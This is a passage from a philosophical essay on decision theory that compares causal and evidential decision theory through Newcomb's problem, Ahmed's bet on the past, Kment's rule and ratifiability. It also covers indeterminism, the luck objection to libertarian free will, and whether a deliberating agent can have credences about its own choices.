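Each state allows only one action, so on the "no decision" view there is no advice to give. But Barbara is practically certain of Q, so she can expect to lose $100 if she takes A₁, whereas anyone who takes A₂ wins $100. Ian is practically certain of R, so he can expect $200 from A₁. Barbara should therefore take A₂ and Ian should take A₁, and a theory that treats them alike is incomplete.

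In another of their cases, the past has ruled out exactly one of three options, and the agent doesn't know which. A₁ pays $100 if the past has ruled out A₁ and nothing otherwise. A₂ and A₃ each pay $10 unless the past has ruled them out. With a credence of one third in each state, CDT values A₁ at about $33 and the others at about $7 each, so it recommends A₁. But the agent can take A₁ only when it pays nothing, so it should take A₂ or A₃ for a sure $10. CDT's bad advice can't be due to the lack of a choice, because the agent has two possible actions whatever the past was like. Even Sobel and Joyce should agree that it faces a decision.

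Kment objects to a further part of Joyce's treatment. Suppose an agent is very confident, but not certain, of a deterministic theory that would fix its action. Joyce's advice is to evaluate the options on the assumption that the theory is false, because only then is there a choice to make. Now suppose the agent must bet for or against determinism:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
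|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | wins $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | loses $1,000,000 | wins $1 |

If the agent considers only the right-hand column, it should bet against determinism to win a dollar. But if its credence in determinism is 0.99, that bet is worth about −$990,000, while the opposite bet is worth $990,000. Kment takes this to refute any natural generalisation of Joyce's proposal. It is also a problem for the argument from noise, if that argument is meant as advice to reason as though one's action were undetermined. An agent may be right to think its action is probably undetermined, but it can't ignore the chance of being wrong when so much money is at stake.

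### Kment's rule

Kment agrees with Ahmed that a determinist needs advice, and thinks the right advice depends on whether the agent believes its action is determined. He starts from the principle that an agent should accept the facts its decision doesn't affect, whatever they are, and ask which option is best given those facts. Giving weight to possibilities in which those facts are different is wishful thinking.

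This is slightly different from the usual idea that an agent should choose the action with the best effects. Suppose you and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses it today. You know that Mary will press hers this evening. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, and if you don't, Mary will. An agent that cared about causing good results would have to press. But the improvement will happen either way, so if you don't care who causes it, pressing has no advantage.

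Kment next imagines an adviser, a better-informed version of the agent who knows all the facts that the decision doesn't affect. The agent should value each option at their best estimate of the value the adviser would give it. When those facts leave every option possible, the result is CDT. When they rule an option out, the adviser can't give it any value, just as Pruss's Fred can't. Pruss infers that deliberation has broken down. Kment proposes instead that the agent evaluate each option *on the assumption that the unaffected facts permit it*.

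If an agent is certain that the facts fix its choice, then they permit one-boxing only if it takes one box. So to assume that they permit one-boxing is to assume that it takes one box, which is how EDT evaluates the option. If the agent is certain that the facts leave its choice open, the assumption tells it nothing new, and the result is CDT. In between, the value is a weighted average:

value of A = w × (EDT's value of A if the facts fix the choice) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value of A if they leave it open)

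The weight w is the agent's credence that the facts fix its choice, given that those facts permit A. Kment takes no side on whether determinism is compatible with freedom. The agent assumes that an option is possible because an impossible option has no value to estimate.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, let d be the agent's credence that the past and the laws fix its choice. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and that these odds and the predictor's reliability are the same whether or not the choice is fixed. Then the million is as likely to be in the opaque box as not.

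| | If the facts fix the choice (EDT) | If they leave it open (CDT) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Two-boxing | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The facts permit one-boxing if they leave the choice open, which has a credence of 1 − d, or if they fix one-boxing, which has a credence of d/2. So w is (d/2)/(1 − d/2), and by symmetry it is the same for two-boxing. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if the facts fix the choice and worse by $1,000 if they don't, so the agent should take one box when

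979,000w > 1,000(1 − w)

This holds when w is greater than 1/980, and so when d is greater than about 0.2%. With d at 1%, one-boxing is worth about $502,460 and two-boxing about $498,540.

So the rule recommends two-boxing only if the agent is more than 99.8% confident that its choice is open. Somebody who gives Bohmian mechanics a credence of only 1% should take one box. A credence this small is enough because the prize is a thousand times the bonus. If the prize were $10,000 and the bonus still $1,000, one-boxing would require a credence of about 18.5% that the facts fix the agent's choice.

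The predictor's reliability matters less than one might expect. An agent that is certain the facts fix its choice should take one box even if the predictor is only 60% reliable, since one-boxing then has an expected value of $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. An agent that is certain its choice is open should take both boxes, even if it is also certain that the prediction is correct.

Kment therefore has to reject the principle that an option is better if it gives a better outcome in every state that the choice doesn't affect. He points out that this principle also favours the losing option in Ahmed's bet on the past, so it needs some restriction anyway. He applies it only when assuming that an option is possible doesn't change the probabilities of the states.

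A further case favours Kment's rule over selective CDT, under which an agent disregards only outcomes that would certainly break the laws. The agent is certain that determinism is true. Yesterday somebody tossed a coin that had a 40% chance of heads, and the agent hasn't seen the result. Let P be the proposition that the past determines that the agent keeps its arm down. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails.

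Because of the coin, each option could win or lose consistently with the laws, so selective CDT excludes nothing. With a credence p in P, it values raising the arm at 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down at 0.6p, so it recommends raising. But if the agent raises its arm, P is false and the agent wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40% chance. If the agent keeps its arm down, P is true and it wins if the coin landed tails, which has a 60% chance. Kment's rule gives exactly these values.

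### A chance of 0.999999

An agent might instead be certain that its choice is almost, but not completely, determined. It knows that the past and the laws give one of its options a chance of 0.999999, but not which option. The predictor is 99% reliable, as before. Both options are possible, so Kment's rule gives the same values as CDT, $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. If the agent became certain that the chance was exactly 1, the values would change to $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. A one-in-a-million chance of acting otherwise is therefore enough to change the rule's recommendation from one box to both.

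Kment discusses this himself, imagining an agent that is first certain that the chance is 0.99, then that it is 0.999, and so on. The values stay the same until the agent becomes certain that the facts determine its choice, and then they jump. He replies that the jump follows from two reasonable claims. The values depend on how likely the million is, and the agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is possible. As long as the agent is certain that both options are possible, assuming this gives it no evidence about the million. Once it is certain of determinism, assuming that one-boxing is possible amounts to assuming that it takes one box, and its credence in the million rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

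This explains where the jump comes from and shows that the rule is consistent. It doesn't show that the jump is acceptable, because someone who finds it absurd can treat it as a reason to reject the second claim. In a large group of people whose choices are determined, the one-boxers leave with an average of about $990,000 and the two-boxers with about $11,000. The averages are about the same in a large group whose choices have a chance of 0.999999. People couldn't easily find out which group they were in, because someone with a chance of 0.999999 who faced the same choice a million times would have about a 37% probability of making no exceptions.

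The jump is also awkward for Kment's view that raising the hand in Ahmed's bet on the past is self-undermining. Suppose the past gives the bettor's action a chance of 0.999999 instead of determining it, so that about 999,999 in every million people who raise their hands lose a dollar. Raising the hand still looks self-undermining, but under Kment's rule the bettor should raise her hand if she is certain that her action isn't determined.

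In practice, few agents would reach the jump. The rule's values change smoothly with the agent's *credence* that it is determined, and they jump only when the agent is certain what the *chance* is and that chance reaches 1. Someone who can't tell a chance of 0.999999 from a chance of 1 should give some credence to each, and a credence of 0.2% in a chance of 1 is enough for the rule to recommend one-boxing. So physical indeterminism alone wouldn't bring back CDT's advice, because the agent would also have to be almost certain that the indeterminism affects this particular choice. For an agent that was almost certain of this, noise would change the rule's advice, but in Ahmed's bet the original advice is good and the new advice would be bad.

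### The three blackboards

The rule can also recommend a claim that the agent thinks is probably false. Kment's example is a variant of the bet on the laws, in which the agent must assert or deny a deterministic theory L and wants only to speak the truth. There are three blackboards in the room, and exactly one carries a true message. A random device chose which one it would be, with these chances:

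| Message | Chance that it is the true one |
|---|---|
| L is true, and the past determines that you deny it | 60% |
| L is true, and the past determines that you assert it | 10% |
| L is false, the laws are indeterministic, and you have a 1/7 chance of asserting L | 30% |

The agent's credence in L is 0.7, and neither asserting nor denying L would be evidence for or against it. Under EDT, asserting L has a value of 0.7 and denying it 0.3, so the agent should assert L, but under Kment's rule the agent should deny it. To evaluate asserting L under that rule, the agent must set aside the 60% message, which makes asserting L impossible. This leaves 10% for L and 30% against, so asserting L has a value of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. To evaluate denying L, the agent must set aside the 10% message. This leaves 60% for L and 30% against, so denying L has a value of 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

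Kment finds this plausible on reflection. Ahmed has defended a principle that implies the opposite. When two bets have the same payoffs and the agent can't affect the propositions they are on, the principle favours the bet on the more probable proposition. Kment replies that the principle can't be right as it stands. Suppose raising your arm is a bet that the past determines that you don't raise it, and you think this proposition is probably true. The principle then favours raising your arm, but if you raise it, you are certain to lose.

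That is a good objection to the principle, but it doesn't make the advice about the blackboards attractive. Of a thousand agents in this position, about 143 assert L, and 100 of them are right. About 857 deny L, and only 257 of them are right. In the arm-raising bet, the agent's action is decisive evidence about the proposition, so the more probable proposition is the wrong one to bet on. The agent with the blackboards has no such evidence. A causal decision theorist can say that the agents who wrongly denied L had no alternative, so their failures don't count against denying it. But an agent deciding whether to deny L doesn't know whether it is one of them.

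### Studying agents that cannot exist

Even if we could set aside believers in determinism, and every real agent had some chance of acting otherwise, Premise 3 could still be wrong, because a theory can study impossible cases to explain possible ones. Physics students learn about frictionless slopes, although none exist, because the slope's effect is easier to understand without friction, which they can add later.

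*Decisions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this approach. It assumes that each state of an agent's brain leads to only one choice. It acknowledges in a note that this simplifies quantum mechanics, but argues that the simplification makes little difference because quantum mechanics only replaces a determined outcome with a determined probability distribution. When a commenter objected that quantum randomness disproves determinism, someone answered that it would be foolish to attempt a quantum decision theory before we have one that works for Newtonian physics. Another reply was that if determinism is the source of the trouble, a quantum decision theory might be easier to develop.

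The essay also argues that doubting whether anyone could predict a human perfectly is not enough to dismiss Newcomb's problem, because the contestant could be a program whose source code the predictor has. The hardware might still fail occasionally, but the case would be far closer to the idealised one than any human choice.

An idealised case is a good guide if the theory gives similar results in slightly less idealised cases, as with the exact software twins in *Can you control the past?*. In the usual version of their prisoner's dilemma, EDT gives an expected sentence of one year for staying silent and five years for confessing. If the copies match only 99% of the time, the figures become 1.07 and 4.95 years, so EDT recommends silence in both cases, while CDT recommends confessing in both. The exact twins therefore show what the theories recommend to very similar agents that somebody could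 build, and the theories would still disagree about those agents if we excluded exact twins as impossible.

The comparison with friction fails where a theory's advice changes abruptly at the limit. The value EDT assigns to an action can be well defined whenever the action's probability is above zero and undefined when it is zero, and under Kment's rule the value of one-boxing can nearly double when a chance of 0.999999 becomes 1. In such cases, the impossible agent is a poor guide to the possible ones, and premise 3 has some force. But someone who uses premise 3 to defend CDT's advice about Ahmed's bet on the past can't appeal to such a change, because CDT gives the bettor the same advice when the past merely makes her action likely.

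## Whether a random slip counts as the agent's choice

Suppose that Suzie, the bettor in Ahmed's bet on the past, has a real chance of raising her hand even though her past strongly favours lowering it. Some undetermined event must give her that chance. If the event occurs after she has decided, as when a nerve in her arm misfires at random, the movement is a slip. The past and the laws may still have fixed her decision, so the puzzle returns with "decide to raise my hand" in place of "raise my hand". If the event occurs within the decision, her decision is open, but it is hard to see how a random event in her brain gives her more control over what she decides.

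### What an agent chooses between

Textbook examples usually treat ordinary acts as the options. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey described an act as a proposition that the agent can make true at will, such as the proposition that the agent takes red wine to a dinner party. Pollock's *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002) gives an example of how this can go wrong. You would enjoy a film more than a book, but you can only reach the cinema by bus, and there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. If we calculate the value of going to the film by assuming that you go, we rule out the strike, so it can't count against going, however likely it is.

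Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, has a similar case. Jane comes to a raging creek while hiking. She is in fact able to wade across, which would save her a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can. If wading across is one of her options, it comes out best, yet nobody would call her irrational for turning back. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions it can make now. Jane should evaluate *deciding* to wade across, and the possible outcomes of that decision include being swept away. (Schwarz thinks Hedden is wrong to attribute the definition that this case refutes to Jeffrey and Lewis.)

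In both examples, the agent might fail to do what it decides to do. A slip is such a failure, so it belongs among the possible consequences of a decision, along with the strike and the current.

Pollock doubts that decisions are the right options either. Deciding to run for Congress might anger your wife, although she would be delighted if you actually ran, and her anger at the decision seems irrelevant to whether you should run. Trying has its own problems. If you believe that a wooden block has burned to ash, Pollock says, you can't even try to paint it red. Holguín and Lederman (2023), in *Trying without fail*, disagree, arguing that people can try to do what they believe to be impossible, and that anyone who tries to try thereby tries. Pollock's own proposal is to evaluate policies of the form "try to do A if you can":

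value of A = Pr(you can try A) × (value of trying A − value of doing nothing when you could try A)

Suppose you have a 50% chance of being able to try something that would certainly earn you $10. The policy of trying if you can has an expected value of $5, so it is better than a sure $1.

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) also starts from the gap between deciding and acting. If raising your arms were an option, you would have a reason to raise them merely because people who raise their arms aren't paralysed. But descriptions of decisions are often too coarse to serve as options instead. An experienced marksman controls thousands of slightly different ways of holding a rifle, and has no description of the one he picks. Schwarz therefore takes the options to be labels for the internal states that control behaviour, like a robot's motor commands. The robot might be 80% confident that a certain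 command will move it to the left and 20% confident that it will stay put, and it can revise these figures if it learns that the floor is slippery.

Schwarz also says that an act is under an agent's control when it depends on what she believes and wants. A hiker at a junction has this control over which way she turns, whereas someone who has fallen out of a helicopter goes down whatever they believe and want. This kind of control doesn't require indeterminism. A slip is like the fall, because the agent's beliefs and desires don't explain why the hand went up instead of down. On all these accounts, a random slip adds a possible outcome without giving the agent another option.

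### Betting on a decision

We can restate Ahmed's bet in terms of decisions. Let D be the proposition that the past and the laws determine that Suzie *decides* to lower her hand, and suppose they determine one decision or the other. Which bet she takes still depends on how her hand moves, and the stakes are still $10 and $1, but D replaces Ahmed's proposition about her movement. After she decides, there is an objective chance s that her hand does the opposite.

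If Suzie decides to raise her hand, D is false. She loses $1 if her hand obeys her and $10 if it slips. If she decides to lower it, D is true, and she wins $1 or, after a slip, $10. EDT therefore gives:

Deciding to raise: −1 × (1 − s) − 10 × s = −(1 + 9s)

Deciding to lower: 1 × (1 − s) + 10 × s = 1 + 9s

Under CDT, her credence p in D is the same for both decisions:

Deciding to raise: 11p − 1 − 9s

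Deciding to lower: 11p − 10 + 9s

The first is larger by 9 − 18s, so CDT recommends deciding to raise whenever slips happen less than half the time. Each movement of her hand now has a non-zero chance, as premise 2 requires, but Suzie is still certain to lose money if she follows CDT, and chance affects only whether she loses $1 or $10.

When movements counted as the options, noise of a little over 9% was enough to make EDT agree with CDT about these stakes. Noise that consists of slips doesn't have this effect once we count decisions instead. Suppose that s is 20% and that, of a thousand people, 500 decide to raise their hands and 500 decide to lower them:

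| | Hand obeys | Hand slips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 decide to raise | 400 lose $1 | 100 lose $10 | −$2.80 |
| 500 decide to lower | 400 win $1 | 100 win $10 | $2.80 |

Of the 500 people whose hands went up, 400 lost $1 each and 100 slipped and won $10 each, for an average gain of $1.20. The 500 whose hands went down lost an average of $1.20. EDT applied to movements therefore recommends raising. But the average for raised hands is positive only because it includes people who had decided to lower theirs, and nobody can decide to slip. The same problem arises when an agent judges an action it would take only through a malfunction.

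A defender of the noise reply might answer, with Pollock, that decisions can fail too. An addicted smoker may be unable to decide to stop, and somebody may decide to go shopping but keep getting distracted. But Billy could then offer a bet on whatever inner event the agent controls. On Schwarz's account, that event is selecting a label, and the labels are logically independent of every ordinary claim about the world. So selecting the label for raising never strictly contradicts D in the agent's own probabilities. It can still be very strong evidence against D, and Ahmed's bet under indeterministic laws needed only strong evidence.

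### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Jeffrey once tried to use the gap between deciding and acting to make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) added a test called ratifiability. An agent supposes that it has made a decision, then compares carrying it out with doing something else. The decision is ratifiable if carrying it out is at least as good as every alternative.

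Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable about what the agent *decides* and can't foresee slips. The evidential values are:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 (a slip) |
| Has decided on both boxes | $10,000 (a slip) | $11,000 |

Under Jeffrey's ratifiability test, the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable but the decision to take one isn't, because an agent that has decided on one box would be better off if its hand slipped and took both. The rate of slips doesn't affect the values the test compares, so a one-in-a-trillion chance is enough for the test to apply. If the chance is zero, the probability of the million given "decides on one box but takes both" is 0/0, and the test has no result. Jeffrey accepted that the test applies only if the agent thinks it might not carry out its decision.

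A tiny amount of noise turns an undefined value into definite advice, which seems to support premise 4, but the advice depends on the kind of slip. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable about what the agent's hand will *do*, including any slips. Someone who has decided on one box but takes both can then expect only $11,000, and someone who has decided on both but takes one can expect $990,000, so only the decision to take one box is ratifiable. The two predictors give opposite results however rare the slips are.

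Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise definition that doesn't need slips. We first list the states of the world that the agent can't affect, which in Newcomb's problem are a full box and an empty one. Then we use the agent's credences in those states, given that it takes action A, to value every action:

A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B, Σ Cr(K | A) × U(A and K) ≥ Σ Cr(K | A) × U(B and K)

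If A is one-boxing and B is two-boxing, the left side is $990,000 and the right side is $991,000, as before. The test no longer depends on noise, but only because someone chose the states using causal judgment. Jeffrey's original theory avoided causal notions.

Skyrms also asks whether EDT and CDT come to agree as an agent becomes certain what it will do. A demon that never errs might give you 1 unit for act 1 or 2 units for act 2 if you do what it predicted, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, the acts are worth 1 and 2 throughout your deliberation. But if you end up certain that you will perform act 1, you are certain that the demon predicted it, so under CDT act 1 is worth 1 and act 2 is worth 0. Skyrms proves that no coherent model of deliberation in which the relevant probabilities change continuously can make the theories agree in the limit from every coherent starting point.

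If Suzie has decided to raise her hand, D is false, and raising loses less than lowering would. If she has decided to lower it, D is true, and she would win more by raising it. So only the decision to raise is ratifiable, even though it means taking a bet she is certain to lose, and rare slips don't change this.

Jeffrey later gave up the 1983 test, and in *Decision* he concedes that it failed in some cases. Rabinowicz once held that an option's ratifiability gives an agent some reason to choose it, but he came to think that it gives none.

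### Chance within the decision

A defender of noise can instead place the chance event within the decision, so that D is false whatever Suzie decides. Schwarz notes in passing that a chancy link between attitudes and decisions could cause problems for his account of what an agent can do, because there might be no particular decision that a given set of beliefs and desires would produce.

An example in *Decision* shows how chance can leave an agent without a choice. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. In Jeffrey's version, smokers with one form of the gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke, and smokers with the other form have a 50% chance. A smoker who believes this can't bring the probability of quitting close to 1, so Jeffrey says that neither quitting nor continuing is an option. In his words, "you yourself are the chance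 mechanism", so the smoker has a substantial chance of acting either way but no decision to make.

Philosophers of action discuss a general form of this worry. Libertarians about free will hold that people sometimes act freely and that they could not do so if determinism were true. According to the luck objection, indeterminism doesn't help. Van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, calls one form of it the *Mind* argument, after the journal that often published it. According to this argument, an act that occurs by chance isn't under the agent's control, so the agent didn't perform it freely.

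Van Inwagen's replay argument illustrates the objection. Alice has to choose between telling the truth and lying, and nothing in the past or the laws settles which she will do. She tells the truth. God then repeatedly rewinds the world to just before her choice and lets it run again. *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) quotes a passage in which Alice has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after 1,001 runs. Anyone watching would conclude that the next run is a matter of chance. But the first run was no different from the others, so its outcome seems to have been a matter of chance too.

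Some libertarians reply that agents cause their decisions directly, in a way that isn't just one event causing another. Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*, explains that van Inwagen first presents the objection without this kind of causation and then adds it. Van Inwagen thinks it makes no difference, because if we replay the situation, the agent will cause the decision in some runs and not in others.

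Widerker and Schnall, in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, report that libertarians standardly answer the luck objection by saying it begs the question. It assumes that an undetermined decision is a random occurrence, which libertarians deny. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, responds by asking libertarians how an undetermined action differs from an openly randomised outcome that nobody would call a free action. Shabo thinks they have no plausible answer.

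Pruss (2022) objects to the replay argument on different grounds. Pruss says that if Alice did the same thing in every run, that would count against her control, and that the remaining possible pattern would be neutral at best. Since not every possible result can be evidence against the same hypothesis, a steady mixture of truths and lies must be neutral or support her control. This seems right as a point about evidence, but it doesn't explain what her control consists in.

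### Kane, Mele and Balaguer

Robert Kane tries to explain how the agent can be responsible whichever way the chance event goes. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked. She tries to make herself stop and help while also trying to make herself go on. The conflict causes undetermined activity in her brain, and each effort hinders the other. Whichever effort succeeds, she does something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. A slip differs in this respect, because someone whose hand slips wasn't trying to move it that way. Critics reply that she may be responsible for each effort without controlling which one succeeds.

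Alfred Mele takes the luck objection seriously and offers libertarians two responses. The first is to place the indeterminism earlier, in which considerations come to mind, and let the agent's judgment settle the decision from there. This protects the agent's control, but it doesn't help with a bet on the past, because Billy can make the bet about the moment after the considerations came to mind. The second is to accept some luck at the moment of decision. Mele imagines Bob, who has promised to toss a coin at noon to start a football game and is offered $50 to do it two minutes late. Given exactly the same past, Bob might decide to cheat or to toss the coin on time. But the chances of each are partly his own doing, because his earlier choices helped shape his character.

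Balaguer (2012), in *A Scientifically Reputable Version of Indeterministic Libertarian Free Will*, responds to the luck objection by arguing that indeterminism can increase a person's control over "torn decisions", where they have equally good reasons for two or more options and decide without resolving the conflict. If such a decision is undetermined in the right way, nothing else made the person choose as they did, so Balaguer thinks the indeterminism puts the person in charge. Whether people have this kind of freedom is then an empirical question about what happens in their brains. Balaguer contrasts this with a case in which a person's desires cause their decisions but leave a little to chance, where the decisions still belong to the person despite the chance.

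Most of the noise that the argument against the puzzles relies on resembles this second case. A tiny chance that Suzie decides against a clear preference gives her nothing that Balaguer values. A torn decision would give her something he values, but it arises only when a person's reasons are evenly balanced. Decision theory has little advice for someone who values two options equally. One exception is a person torn between the arguments for CDT and EDT, who might well be torn about which hand movement to choose.

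### Free choices that others can predict

If the libertarians are right and Suzie's decision is both undetermined and fully her own, the bets on deterministic laws lose much of their force, since a different decision needn't break any law. Newcomb's problem and the bet on the past require only that a past state be good evidence about the choice, which it can be even when the choice is free. Van Inwagen gave Alice nearly even odds, but libertarianism doesn't require them. An honest person, for example, may be free to lie and hardly ever do it. A reader of Pruss's post pointed out that an agent might be disposed to choose the same way 99.9999% of the time and still be able to choose otherwise.

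Newcomb's problem needs far less predictability than this. Suppose half the population would take one box in 51 of every 100 replays, and the other half would take both boxes equally often. Nothing determines what any of them does. The predictor can tell which group a person is in and predicts accordingly, but the people don't know their own group. The prediction then matches the choice 51% of the time, whichever choice a person makes. EDT values one box at $510,000 and both boxes at $491,000, while CDT still recommends both boxes. Replays of any one of these choices would look much like coin tosses.

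The conflict would disappear only if the predictor could learn nothing about the choice from the past. Balaguer's torn decisions might come close to meeting this condition, but most decisions don't, and Kane doesn't think they need to in order to be free. On his view, undetermined struggles like the businesswoman's happen occasionally and form a person's character. That character may then determine much of what the person does, and those later acts can still be free. If Suzie's character settles which way she decides to move her hand, Billy can offer her a bet on the character she had yesterday.

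## Predicting your own decision

Billy may foresee which way Suzie will move her hand while Suzie is still unsure. Her uncertainty concerns her credences, and she could have it whether or not the laws leave her movement open. The argument from noise tends to conflate this kind of uncertainty with indeterminism in the laws. EDT divides by the agent's *credence* that it will perform an action, whereas premise 2, that every real agent has some chance of acting otherwise, is about the laws.

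Physical indeterminism and uncertainty about one's own decision don't require each other. The next move of a chess program with no random element has a chance of 1, but the program has no information about which move it will be until it has searched the position. Suppose instead that a woman is choosing between $5 and $10, and that she has a device in her brain that makes her take the $5 when radioactive decay triggers it, which happens once in a million choices. Her action is undetermined, but if she knows about the device, she should be 99.9999% confident that she will take the $10. If she has never heard of it, she may be completely certain that she will. Her credence in taking the $5 is then zero, and EDT's formula fails even though her action is undetermined.

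### The thesis that deliberation excludes self-prediction

Some philosophers think that a deliberating agent should have no credences about which of its present options it will choose. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) proposes that an adequate decision model contains no probabilities for acts, except trivial ones such as the probability of an act given that same act. Isaac Levi defends a similar thesis under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", but he allows an agent to have credences about what other people will do and about what it will do on other occasions.

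Spohn's simplest argument is that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own possible acts would play no part in its decision. The agent considers what each act would lead to and how much it would like the result, then chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act was. When people say they are unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, Spohn takes them to mean that they are unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, such as being offered 1,000 marks to do it.

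The ban also covers every event that depends probabilistically on the act. For an act H and an event A, the rules of probability give:

P(H) = (P(A) − P(A | not-H)) / (P(A | H) − P(A | not-H))

If an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a 95% reliable predictor has a credence of 0.23 that the million is in the box, its credence that it will take one box must be (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.2. So an agent without a credence about its choice can't have one about the contents of the box.

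A second argument concerns measuring credences by bets. If someone will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, we can take their credence in rain to be 0.7. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* reconstructs Spohn's reasons for thinking that this method fails for one's own acts. Suppose act A is worth 4 units less to the agent than act B. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 has a net gain of 5, so the agent does best to buy it and perform A. A bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6 has a net gain of only 2, so the agent does best to decline it and perform B. But both bets cost two thirds of the prize, so an agent with a definite credence in A ought to treat them alike.

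In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues that credences measured this way would all be 1 or 0. Suppose an agent prefers $10 to $5 and is offered a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the $10. It can guarantee that the ticket wins by taking the $10, which it prefers anyway, so it loses nothing by paying any price up to $1. If its credence is the highest price it would pay divided by the prize, its credence that it will take the $10 must be 1, and its credence that it will take the $5 must be 0. Levi also holds that an agent can choose only between actions that it regards as serious possibilities. Taking the $5 is then no longer an option, and a principle of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi concludes that a deliberating agent should not have credences about what it will choose.

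### Objections to the thesis

Rabinowicz replies that the net gain is all that matters to the agent only if the agent is certain to perform A after betting on it. Someone who places a bet on an act has not yet decided to perform it. Rabinowicz points out that a driver may be willing to swerve and accelerate past a slow vehicle, but unwilling to accelerate if unsure of swerving. Similarly, an agent may be willing to take the $10 and buy the ticket, but unwilling to buy the ticket on its own. Levi answers that the agent controls both parts, so it has no room to doubt that the combination will happen if chosen. If the agent considers the bet on its own, it has stopped deliberating about the act.

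Rabinowicz grants that agents have no ordinary betting rates for their present options, but concludes that betting rates are the wrong measure of credence here, because offering a bet changes the credence it is supposed to reveal. For example, Hájek writes in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that he is highly confident he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident after accepting a bet that pays a million dollars if he does.

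Levi concedes that an agent could have credences about its options without being incoherent, but calls them useless for deliberation. Rabinowicz disagrees, since an agent that thinks it is unlikely to choose an unattractive option can save effort by spending less time on it. Rabinowicz also asks why the agent should give up a harmless credence. If it had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose today, starting to deliberate does not undermine that evidence.

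Hájek offers several cases in which it seems natural to keep the credence. In one, someone is choosing between two jobs when one employer raises its salary offer by $10,000. The candidate can recognise that they are now more likely to accept that job, although they haven't decided. In another, you know a great deal about an agent's situation and have credences about what the agent will do. Then you find out that the agent is you, and it would be odd if your credences suddenly vanished.

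Hájek's most relevant objection is that Spohn and Levi's view conflicts with the principle that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally have a credence equal to it. Suppose a physicist tells Suzie, while she is deliberating, that her chance of raising her hand is 0.001. By this principle, her credence that she will raise it should be 0.001, but according to Spohn and Levi she should have no credence about it at all. Hájek keeps the principle, and anyone who wants physical noise to give EDT a non-zero denominator has to side with him, because noise can affect the formula only through the agent's credences.

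Other philosophers accept only a weaker thesis, that an agent can't be *certain* what it will do while it deliberates. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) rejects even this. Suppose someone who keeps skipping their morning walk pays neuroscientists to ensure that they will decide to walk at 7:30 every day. One cold morning they decide to stay on the couch, but at 7:30 they change their mind and decide to walk. Throughout, they can remain confident that the scientists will succeed. Now suppose someone has a genetic condition that gives them a 30% chance of a terminal illness, and no decision of theirs can affect this. They are uncertain about the illness but have nothing to decide. Hieronymi concludes that an agent needs to regard the result as depending on its decision, and can do this while being certain what the decision will be.

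If Hieronymi is right, people can deliberate while giving one of their options a credence of zero, as the walker does in being certain they won't stay at home. Hieronymi thinks people can decide without imagining the alternative in any detail, just as they can settle whether two times two is four without imagining that it isn't. EDT requires more than this, because applying it takes a value for staying at home.

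### Joyce's view and Liu and Price's defence

Joyce also rejects the thesis, and treats an intention as a kind of belief that helps make itself true. On this view, deliberating agents are free to believe what they like about their own acts, and the evidence they create by making up their minds can outweigh any earlier correlation. This is Joyce's answer to Jeffrey's late view that Newcomb problems are not real decisions. Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do, and that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, conclude that Joyce and Levi differ mainly in terminology, because Levi would count the states Joyce calls beliefs about one's own act as intentions.

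Liu and Price (2019) defend a version of the thesis against Hájek in a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness*. They first argue that temporary gaps in a person's credences are common. Before lunch, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. Saying that she is still 75% confident would be misleading, but she doesn't yet have a new credence. Since deliberation is also a process of updating, we should expect similar gaps while a person deliberates.

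Liu and Price's main argument uses what Richard Moran calls transparency. When you wonder whether you believe it is raining, you normally consider the weather, without inspecting your own mind. Likewise, when you wonder what you are about to do, you normally consider what is worth doing. Liu and Price imagine a guesthouse owner asking whether you will have toast, and then whether you *expect* to order toast this morning. While you are still deciding, the two questions are the same. Hájek points out that an agent knows more about itself than any observer does. Liu and Price reply that the agent learns what it will do by deciding, and that while it is deciding, it can't also treat its choice as something to predict from evidence.

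Two agents can choose equally randomly even though only one has a credence about its choice while making it. For example, two imaginary creatures might each move left or right at random. The first tosses an internal coin while its processor keeps running, so during the toss it can have a credence of 0.5 that it will move left. The second unplugs its whole processor and tosses that, so it can't consider evidence or have a credence about its movement until the processor is running again.

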